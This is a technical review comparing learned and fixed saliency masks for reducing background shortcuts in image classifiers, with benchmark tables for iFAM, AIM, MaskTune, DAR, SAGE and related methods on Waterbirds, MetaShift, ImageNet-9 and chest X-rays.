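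The selector builds on PDiscoFormer, an earlier method that divides each image into $K$ parts plus the background. Every part has a *prototype*, a learned vector that all classes share, so one part might correspond to heads and another to wings. The selector gives each token a weight for every part and for the background, and these weights add up to 1. Additional losses shape the parts. One encodes the assumption that background is more likely near the image's edges. Training also keeps the prototypes different from one another.

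iFAM then makes the weights binary, merges all the parts into one foreground mask and hides the rest. The order matters slightly. A token with weights of 0.3 for the head, 0.3 for the wing and 0.4 for the background has a total foreground weight of 0.6, but iFAM hides it because the background has the largest single weight.

The straight-through estimator lets the classification loss of the second transformer, the predictor, adjust the selector. This requires processing the whole image during training, because hidden tokens need gradients too. After training, the predictor can skip the hidden tokens. Both transformers start from DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels. Most of the selector's pretrained layers stay frozen, while all of the predictor's layers are trained.

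### How a selector can hide the label in the mask

The toy example above showed how a selector trained on classification loss can choose the background. Such a selector can also pass the label to the predictor through its choice of pixels, even without a spurious feature. Jethani and colleagues trained a method called L2X on handwritten digits and let the selector keep a single pixel per image. The predictor still reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel is far too little to identify a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the pixel's position.

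They also proved that this solution is optimal under the usual objective when the image determines the label exactly, there are no more classes than pixels, and the penalty grows with every pixel kept. The best selector then keeps at most one pixel, because any further pixel would increase the penalty without adding information. On Waterbirds, the selector could keep the top left corner for waterbirds and the bottom right for landbirds, and the predictor could classify the images without any pixels from the bird. The centre of a Gaussian mask could encode the label in the same way.

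This also weakens the guarantee that a hard mask seems to provide. iFAM's predictor doesn't receive hidden tokens, but the selector receives the whole image, including the water. If the selector shows a bird's head when the background is water and its tail when the background is land, the predictor can infer the background from which part is visible. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this *feature leakage* because the mask encodes the values of hidden features, and calls it *label leakage* when the mask encodes the label. It reports that no existing method of this kind could guarantee that its masks were free of such encoding. Masks made of parts with a consistent meaning can presumably encode less than masks made of single pixels, but they can still encode something.

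A predictor may contribute to the problem by learning from arbitrary selections. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* using beer reviews, where a selector picks words and a predictor uses them to decide whether the opinion is positive. They trained a selector only to keep 10% of each review, not to choose useful words. The predictor still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. Much of the 95% was overfitting, since accuracy was much lower on validation reviews. But during joint training, the selector learns from such a predictor and can strengthen an accidental pattern until it becomes a code for the label. In one example, the selector chose a full stop as the evidence for a positive review.

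Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which selects pieces of a review that make the predictor give the wrong answer. The predictor is then trained to favor no label when given those pieces. This assumes that the pieces have no connection with the label in the original data. A lake behind a waterbird does have such a connection, so the remedy targets codes created by the selector, not shortcuts already in the dataset.

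Jethani and colleagues propose a check called EVAL-X, which trains a separate classifier on images with half of the pixels hidden at random, then tests it on images masked by the selector. Random masks carry no information about the label, so this classifier can't learn how the selector encodes the label in its masks. If it does much worse on the selected regions than the original predictor, the predictor was probably inferring the label from the mask itself. A classifier retrained on the selector's masks wouldn't reveal this, because it could learn the encoding too. Like the attacker, however, EVAL-X can't detect shortcuts, because a classifier trained this way on Waterbirds would also learn that water suggests a waterbird.

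### Which components of iFAM help

Aniraj and colleagues removed or changed one component of iFAM at a time. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the version of MetaShift with indoor test images, and accuracy on Waterbird200. All versions use four parts unless the table says otherwise:

| Version | MetaShift | Waterbird200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full iFAM | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Soft masks | 86.3% | 85.7% |
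| Second stage frozen | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| No classification loss in the first stage | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| No second stage | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, no mask | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The fifth row is the ordinary selector and predictor, trained without the losses that shape the parts. On MetaShift it beat the unmasked network by 2.3 points, compared with the full method's gain of 11.8. One would expect the smaller gain if the selector kept much of the indoor and outdoor scenery, which helps to tell cats from dogs in the training images.

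On Waterbird200, the same simple selector gained almost 12 points over the unmasked network. The training photographs there have no artificial correlation, and distinguishing 200 species requires detail from the bird, so training on the classification loss leads the selector to keep the bird. A selector trained on that loss alone therefore seems to work best where the shortcut is weak. AIM only partly fits this pattern. On the harsher version of Waterbirds, it greatly improved ConvNeXt-tiny but raised the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-101 only from 36.5% to 38.8%.

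The fifth row also reduces the number of parts from four to one, so the part-shaping losses may not account for the whole 9.5-point drop on MetaShift.

Removing the second stage lowered performance the most. It left only a late mask, which did slightly worse on MetaShift than no mask. Soft masks lowered performance by only 2.3 points on MetaShift and 0.4 on Waterbird200, so leaving a little background visible does much less harm than masking after the backbone has processed all of it.

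### When one of the parts is the living room

Even with the part-shaping losses, a part can be spurious. When Aniraj and colleagues used eight parts on MetaShift, worst-group accuracy was 78.8%, almost 10 points lower than with four. In the maps, most parts covered consistent regions, but one covered indoor objects, which appear mostly with cats in the training images. An animal may not have enough distinct regions for eight parts, which would leave some of them free to represent furniture. The problem also occurred with only two parts, where one covered the animals and the other covered objects that often appear with them.

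Each part represents roughly the same thing in every image, so one can remove a bad part after training. Leaving the indoor part out of the mask raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7% without retraining. Removing any of the other parts lowered accuracy or made no difference. The classifier probably still works with a part missing because training randomly dropped 30% of the parts.

A person can spot such a part by looking at a few images. Aniraj and colleagues also suggest finding it automatically by removing each part in turn and measuring accuracy on validation images. These images again have to include enough cases where the shortcut fails.

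They combined this with a second correction, which removes individual tokens that don't resemble their part. They measured how far each part's training tokens were from its prototype, and at test time discarded any token further away than 99% of the training tokens. With both corrections, worst-group accuracy on MetaShift reached 83.0%, still below the 88.6% of the version with four parts. On Waterbird200 with eight parts, removing unusual tokens raised the average overlap (IoU) between the mask and the bird from 68.6% to 72.4%, but raised accuracy only from 86.2% to 86.9%.

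On the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax X-rays, one part covered the centre of the chest, where drains are common and the disease is rare. Removing it raised the worst-group AUC from 0.659 to 0.673 but lowered the overall AUC from 0.921 to 0.906. Token removal raised the worst-group AUC to 0.690.

The same corrections did little for PDiscoFormer, which applies its parts as a late mask. Its worst-group accuracy on MetaShift rose from 75.5% to 76.8%, and its worst-group AUC on SIIM-ACR stayed close to 0.481, presumably because information about the spurious part had already spread to other cells.

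### Attention methods from 2026

Formby and colleagues apply a learned mask at the input, as iFAM does, but with a convolutional network and soft values. A U-Net, an architecture often used for segmentation, gives every pixel a mask value $M$ between 0 and 1, and noise replaces whatever the mask removes:

$$x_{\text{masked}}=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot N$$

The noise $N$ has the same mean and standard deviation as the image, which makes the fill less conspicuous than a black patch. A ResNet-18 classifies both the masked image and the original. Training combines a classification loss for each version, a smoothness loss for the mask, and a loss that keeps the features of the two versions similar.

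Formby and colleagues use an unusual sparsity loss, which compares the distribution of mask values with a beta distribution that has most of its weight near 0 and 1. This pushes the selector to clearly keep or hide most parts of the image, whereas a penalty on the mask's average value would allow it to dim the whole image evenly. The beta distribution has a mean of 0.29, but the masks on ImageNet averaged about 0.5. On ultrasound images, hiding the black border was nearly enough to satisfy the loss, and the masks often kept the whole central area of the scan.

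They trained on ImageNet and then pasted the objects onto other backgrounds:

| Model and input | Ordinary ImageNet | Swapped backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ResNet-18 | 70.2% | 57.2% |
| Their model, unmasked image | 69.8% | 57.3% |
| Their model, masked image | 68.0% | 60.0% |

The masks improved results on the swapped backgrounds by 2.8 points, but only when they were also applied at test time. With the original image as input, the jointly trained classifier was no more robust than the plain one. The loss that keeps the two sets of features similar may limit the benefit, because it favors masks that preserve whatever the unmasked classifier uses, including the background. On the small CIFAR-100 images, masking lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%.

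None of these losses favours the object over a background that predicts the label. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) addresses this through the training data. The method, DAR, freezes the convolutional layers of a trained ERM model. It then trains an attention module and a new last layer on the same kind of small, balanced dataset that DFR uses, where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

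The attention module replaces average pooling, the step that reduces each channel to one number. Suppose a channel has four cells: a bird cell with a value of 3, a water cell with a value of 5, and two cells with a value of 0. The average is 2, of which the water contributes 1.25. DFR can only raise or lower the weight of this average, which combines bird and water. If the attention module gives the bird cell a weight of 0.9 and the water cell a weight of 0.05, the result is 2.95, of which the water contributes 0.25.

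Chew and Wang measured reliance on each half of a Dominoes image by replacing that half with the same half of another image and recording how much the output changed. The vehicle, which determines the label, accounted for 69.9% of the total effect with ERM, 81.6% with DFR and 95.2% with DAR. When they trained the attention module to predict the digit instead, the vehicle's share fell to 6.1%. So the module is equally good at selecting the spurious half, and it selects the vehicle because the data is balanced.

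The gains in accuracy were smaller. The table gives the accuracy on images where the spurious correlation doesn't hold, for ResNet-18s trained from scratch:

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | DAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |

These figures combine all the groups in which the correlation fails instead of giving the accuracy on the worst group, which is why ERM looks so good on CelebA.

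DAR's success on Dominoes seems at odds with the results for iFAM, because DAR's mask is soft and applied late. But Chew and Wang found that most cells in the last feature map still responded almost entirely to one half of the image, so little information had crossed the border between the halves. They measured this only on Dominoes. More mixing on Waterbirds, where water surrounds the bird, would be consistent with the small gain there. Extra parameters don't explain DAR's advantage over DFR, because on a four-class animal dataset, retraining the last convolutional layer along with the classifier involved more parameters than DAR and still did worse. On coloured digits, where no mask can separate shape from colour, DAR did no better than DFR.

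## Learned masks and fixed saliency masks on the benchmarks

On Waterbirds, MaskTune, which uses Grad-CAM masks, reaches a worst-group accuracy of 86.4%, and iFAM, which learns its masks, reaches 97.0%. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the iFAM paper, lists both figures in one table, but the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the masks alone. MaskTune used a ResNet-50 and the corrected images, while iFAM uses a vision transformer that starts from DINOv2. That transformer scores 95.8% when fine-tuned without a mask.

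Other rows of the same table help to separate the effect of the network from that of the mask. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Network | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 63.7% | 62.1% |
| ViT-B, ERM | 80.7% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B from DINOv2, frozen | 88.5% | 72.6% |
| ViT-B from DINOv2, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 76.8% |
| iFAM | 97.0% | 88.6% |

Replacing the ResNet-50 with the fine-tuned DINOv2 transformer adds 32 points on Waterbirds, and iFAM's masks add another 1.2. On MetaShift, the same change adds 15 points and the masks add another 12. The ordinary ViT-B does no better than the ResNet-50 on MetaShift, so most of the 15-point gain comes from pretraining.

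Model size and image resolution also affect worst-group accuracy. *$A^2$* (2026), a paper on choosing image crops from a transformer's attention, reports worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 72.7%, 84.0%, 89.3% and 92.8% for four unmasked DINOv2 transformers, from smallest to largest. Enlarging the images to 518×518 pixels raised the smallest model's accuracy to 81.6%. iFAM also uses 518-pixel images on Waterbirds, whereas AIM uses 224-pixel images.

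### The results in one table

The next table gives pairs of worst-group accuracies, first without the method and then with it. Aniraj and colleagues used FOUND, a 2023 object detector, as a fixed source of masks. The methods in the last two rows use no masks. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) adds generated images to the training set, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) changes how often each image appears in training.

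| Method | Backbone, pretraining | Masks | Group labels | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaskTune | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Fixed, from XGradCAM | None | 80.8 → 86.4 (corrected images) | 61.3 → 66.3 |
| Decompose-and-Compose | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Fixed, from XGradCAM | Validation | 70.8 → 92.3 | 61.3 → 78.3 |
| AutoBackSwap | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Fixed, from a detector trained on 287 marked images | Validation | 74.9 → 93.0 | – |
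| AIM | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Learned, late | None in training | 71.1 → 77.3 | – |
| AIM | ConvNeXt-tiny, ImageNet | Learned, late | None in training | 81.6 → 92.7 | – |
| FOUND masks | ViT-B, DINOv2 | Fixed, early | None in training | 95.8 → 95.2 | 76.8 → 77.1 |
| iFAM | ViT-B, DINOv2 | Learned, early | None in training | 95.8 → 97.0 | 76.8 → 88.6 |
| SAGE | ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | None | 73.2 → 89.5 | 64.2 → 79.1 |
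| Kumar | ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | None | 57.3 → 80.8 | – |

It is fairly safe to compare the two figures in a pair, but mostly not figures from different rows, even when the backbone is the same. On the original Waterbirds images, the plain ResNet-50s in the table range from 57.3% to 74.9%, so two research groups can differ by almost 18 points before either applies a method. Results for the robust methods vary as well. *AIM* lists group DRO with a ResNet-50 at 91.4%, 9 points more than Roder and Schweighofer measured.

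Two pairs of rows can be compared directly. FOUND and iFAM use the same backbone with the same pretraining. MaskTune and Decompose-and-Compose can be compared on MetaShift, where both results come from the same experiments, but not on Waterbirds. But MaskTune's result on MetaShift has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which is larger than its 5-point gain over ERM.

AIM and iFAM train without group labels, but the table shows the best of several settings for each. Picking that setting in advance would require some labelled validation images.

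### A fixed detector and a learned selector on one backbone

FOUND looks for prominent objects in a photograph without using class labels. Aniraj and colleagues call it saliency-based, but here the word refers to what stands out in the image, not to what influenced a classifier. FOUND is therefore not a stand-in for Grad-CAM. It does allow a test of fixed against learned masks, since all the rows below use a ViT-B that starts from DINOv2:

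| Mask | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.8% | 76.8% |
| FOUND, late | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| FOUND, early | 95.2% | 77.1% |
| iFAM, one part | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| iFAM, best number of parts | 97.0% | 88.6% |

Waterbirds hardly separates the methods any more. Early masks from human outlines reach 97.2%, only 1.4 points above using no mask. Luo and colleagues report 642 test images in each of the two waterbird groups. If one of these is the worst group, the 1.8-point gap between FOUND and iFAM is about 12 images.

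The late FOUND mask and the late oracle mask did about equally badly (83.3% and 84.0%). A better outline evidently makes little difference once the network has processed the whole image.

A mask on Waterbirds may not need to depend on the image's content. *$A^2$* reports that the largest DINOv2 transformer scores 92.8% on whole images, 94.9% on a plain centre crop and 95.3% on a crop chosen by attention. The paper attributes the centre crop's success to the birds tending to be near the centre. A fixed central mask would therefore be a useful control for any method tested on Waterbirds.

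The result is clearer on MetaShift, where iFAM scores 11.5 points higher than FOUND. If dogs are the worst group, that is about 30 of the 259 test dogs. A score near 77% on that many images has a standard error of 2.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that FOUND selects prominent objects without any information about the task, so it can keep a sofa or a bicycle that is as prominent as the animal.

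Aniraj and colleagues conclude that letting the classification loss adjust the selector is crucial, but their ablation suggests that this explains only part of iFAM's advantage. A jointly trained selector with one part and no part-shaping losses got 79.1% on MetaShift, just 2 points more than FOUND. With those losses and still one part, iFAM got 86.9%, so most of the advantage appears only when training also includes assumptions about what an object looks like.

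The advantage also depends on the number of parts, as a comparison with PDiscoFormer's late masks shows:

| Parts | PDiscoFormer on MetaShift | iFAM on MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81.0% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 75.5% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 78.8% |

With eight parts, the late mask did better, and iFAM was less than 2 points ahead of FOUND. In iFAM's ablation, the 13-point benefit of the second stage comes from the four-part models, where the difference is largest. Choosing the number of parts in advance would be difficult, because the MetaShift validation set that Luo and colleagues describe has only 81 images.

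The pneumothorax X-rays provide another comparison on a single type of backbone, though without a fixed mask from a detector. The transformers start from RAD-DINO, which is pretrained on medical images. The better of two unmasked classifiers had a worst-group AUC of 0.543, compared with 0.659 for iFAM. Masking with human bounding boxes gave 0.720. But GEORGE, an older method that infers groups by clustering and uses no masks, got 0.634 with an ordinary ResNet-50. A classifier trained with human outlines of the lesions reached 0.820, so there is still much to gain from better information about where the disease is.

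### The missing test of Grad-CAM against learned masks

No published experiment appears to compare Grad-CAM masks with learned masks by training the same backbone on the same data with each. The FOUND experiment would be easy to adapt for this comparison by replacing FOUND's masks with Grad-CAM masks computed from the fine-tuned DINOv2 transformer and leaving everything else unchanged.

The closest evidence so far comes from AIM with a ResNet-50, which raised worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points on the original Waterbirds. MaskTune gained a similar 5.6 points on the corrected version, but there is no reason to expect the same gain on the original images, where MaskTune lost 9 points with a ResNet-18.

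Decompose-and-Compose is in some ways a better match for AIM, because both used a ResNet-50 and their ERM baselines on the original images were almost the same, at 70.8% and 71.1%. Decompose-and-Compose reached 92.3% with fixed XGradCAM masks, while AIM reached 77.3% with learned masks. These results show that how a mask is used can matter more than whether it is learned. They don't show that the fixed masks were better, because Decompose-and-Compose also pasted birds onto new backgrounds and used group labels to choose its settings.

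AIM's own results vary a great deal with the network. The table gives the best variant in each case, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and ordinary accuracy for TravelingBirds:

| Network | Waterbirds | Waterbirds without exceptions | TravelingBirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6 → 92.7 | 39.6 → 78.1 | 59.5 → 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1 → 77.3 | 41.3 → 52.2 | 50.2 → 65.2 |
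| ResNet-101 | 77.6 → 82.4 | 36.5 → 38.8 | 19.5 → 45.1 |

A plain ConvNeXt-tiny does better than a ResNet-50 with masks on the usual version of Waterbirds. ResNet-50's gains from masking are also uncertain. Its baseline on the usual version has a standard deviation of 6 points, about the size of the improvement. On the version without exceptions, the better variant scored 52.2%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and the other scored 40.1%, slightly below the score without a mask.

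Training settings may explain part of the difference between networks. The ConvNeXt backbone used a learning rate of 0.000007 because it needed a much smaller rate to converge, while the ResNets used 0.001. At the higher rate, the ResNets could move further from their pretrained features. Nobody has tested whether this explains their smaller gains on Waterbirds.

An ablation in *AIM* lists the ResNet-50 version at 91.3% on Waterbirds, but the main comparison gives 76.0% for the same configuration. The 91.3% row repeats a ConvNeXt result, including its standard deviation. The "AIM" row in iFAM's results refers to autoregressive image models, an unrelated family of pretrained networks with the same abbreviation.

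The learned Gaussian masks of Raghu and colleagues had a smaller effect on a task like TravelingBirds. They raised accuracy from 25.8% to 30.5% on shifted backgrounds but lowered it by 4 points on backgrounds that matched the training data. The gap between the two accuracies shrank from 53 points to 44, and almost half of that reduction came from the lower accuracy on matching backgrounds.

AIM's masks added 15 to 26 points, several times the gain from the Gaussian masks, but the two gains aren't directly comparable because the networks had different baselines and image sizes. Without masks, accuracy on this task ranges from 19.5% for AIM's ResNet-101 to 59.5% for its ConvNeXt-tiny, and images were 224 pixels for the Gaussian masks and 299 for AIM. The ResNet-101 baseline is suspiciously low. That network also did worse than the ResNet-50 on the ordinary CUB photographs (76.4% against 81.3%),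 so it may have been poorly trained and had more room to improve.

### Background gaps on ImageNet-9

On ImageNet-9, the background gap is 12.5 points for MaskTune and 2.4 for iFAM. Here too, most of the difference has little to do with masks. Aniraj and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with no debiasing whose gap is only 5.4 points:

| Model | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
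| ResNet-50, MaskTune's baseline | 89.8% | 75.6% | 14.2 |
| ResNet-50 with MaskTune | 91.1% | 78.6% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 90.0% | 84.6% | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50 with LLE | 88.3% | 83.4% | 4.9 |
| ViT-B from DINOv2 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| ViT-L, modern recipe | 93.0% | 89.4% | 3.6 |

MaskTune narrowed the gap by 1.7 points from its baseline. The ResNet-50 trained with the modern recipe, without masks, has a gap 8.8 points smaller than that same baseline. This ResNet-50's Mixed-Same accuracy is almost identical to the baseline's, so nearly all of the improvement is on images with misleading backgrounds.

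These ResNet-50s differ in at least two ways: the training task and the training recipe. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained on the nine broad classes, while the modern network learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A meadow may help to tell a dog from a fish, but it is little use for telling two breeds of dog apart, so the larger task favors features of the animal more strongly. Modern recipes also usually train for longer and often mix patches from different images, which may weaken the link between background and label. No experiment here separates the effects of the task and the recipe.

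For iFAM, the more relevant baseline is the DINOv2 transformer, which has a gap of 6.0 points. The masks would then account for up to 3.6 points, although iFAM also adds a second transformer and 120 epochs of training on ImageNet. DINOv2 by itself gives no advantage on this benchmark, since an ordinary ViT-B trained on ImageNet has a gap of 4.6 points and does slightly better on Mixed-Rand, at 87.9%.

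LLE, a debiasing method that doesn't use saliency masks, has a gap half a point smaller than the plain modern ResNet-50's, but only because it loses more accuracy on Mixed-Same than on Mixed-Rand.

### Methods from 2026 that use no masks

The mask-free methods are a useful comparison because some of them also work without group labels. SAGE does this by guessing the groups. Luo and colleagues cluster the training images of each class by their CLIP features and give each cluster its own token, an invented word. They then fine-tune Stable Diffusion to generate an image from a class name and a token, and add more generated images to the smaller clusters. In Waterbirds, two of the rare clusters showed birds on the "wrong" background.

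The generated pictures have two uses. One set doubles the size of the training data, and a smaller set, with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters, serves to retrain the last layer in the manner of DFR. Luo and colleagues tested the two steps separately:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Extra training images only | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
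| Last layer retrained only, best set size | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Both | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, nearly all of the gain comes from the last layer. The ERM network must therefore have already learned usable features of the bird and the hair, and mainly needed to weight them differently. This weakens one argument for masking, that a network won't learn other features until the shortcut is hidden.

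SAGE scores higher on Waterbirds than MaskTune's 86.4%, even though it was tested on the harder, uncorrected images. On CelebA it scores 7.7 points above MaskTune, and neither method uses group labels. On MetaShift, a ResNet-50 trained with SAGE scores slightly higher than the DINOv2 transformer with FOUND masks, 79.1% to 77.1%, but well below iFAM. SAGE's 0.8-point lead over Decompose-and-Compose (78.3%) is smaller than the standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.6 points.

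SAGE relies on CLIP and Stable Diffusion, so Luo and colleagues' description of it as independent of external models is hard to accept. The size of the balanced set also affects the results. Retraining the last layer gave 84.1% on Waterbirds with 8 pictures per token, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16.

Kumar's method uses no outside model except the ImageNet-pretrained network. It heavily blurs every training image and flags those for which the trained classifier's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the images in each of the two groups where bird and background disagree, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Training then starts again, with flagged and unflagged images of each class drawn equally often.

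Kumar's explanation is that the network memorised the exceptions one by one, and that memorised answers are fragile. A simpler reason may be that blur destroys the details of the bird but keeps the colour of the water, so an answer is more likely to stay the same if the background supports it.

Only 169 of the 462 flagged images were true exceptions, but worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. It reached 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels for the same rebalancing, so the flags achieved about four fifths of the gain from true labels. The method required two passes through the network per image and a second training run. The result comes from one dataset and a single run.

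Both methods look for exceptions in the training data, so they have much less to learn from when there are none. For that case, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses linear structure in the features of vision-language models to make them insensitive to the background. The worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier on the unmodified features of a CLIP ConvNeXt fell from 57.1% on the usual Waterbirds to 31.3% on the version without exceptions. The paper reports that its own method performs almost equally well on both versions. With AIM's learned masks, on a different ConvNeXt, accuracy still dropped from 92.7% to 78.1%.
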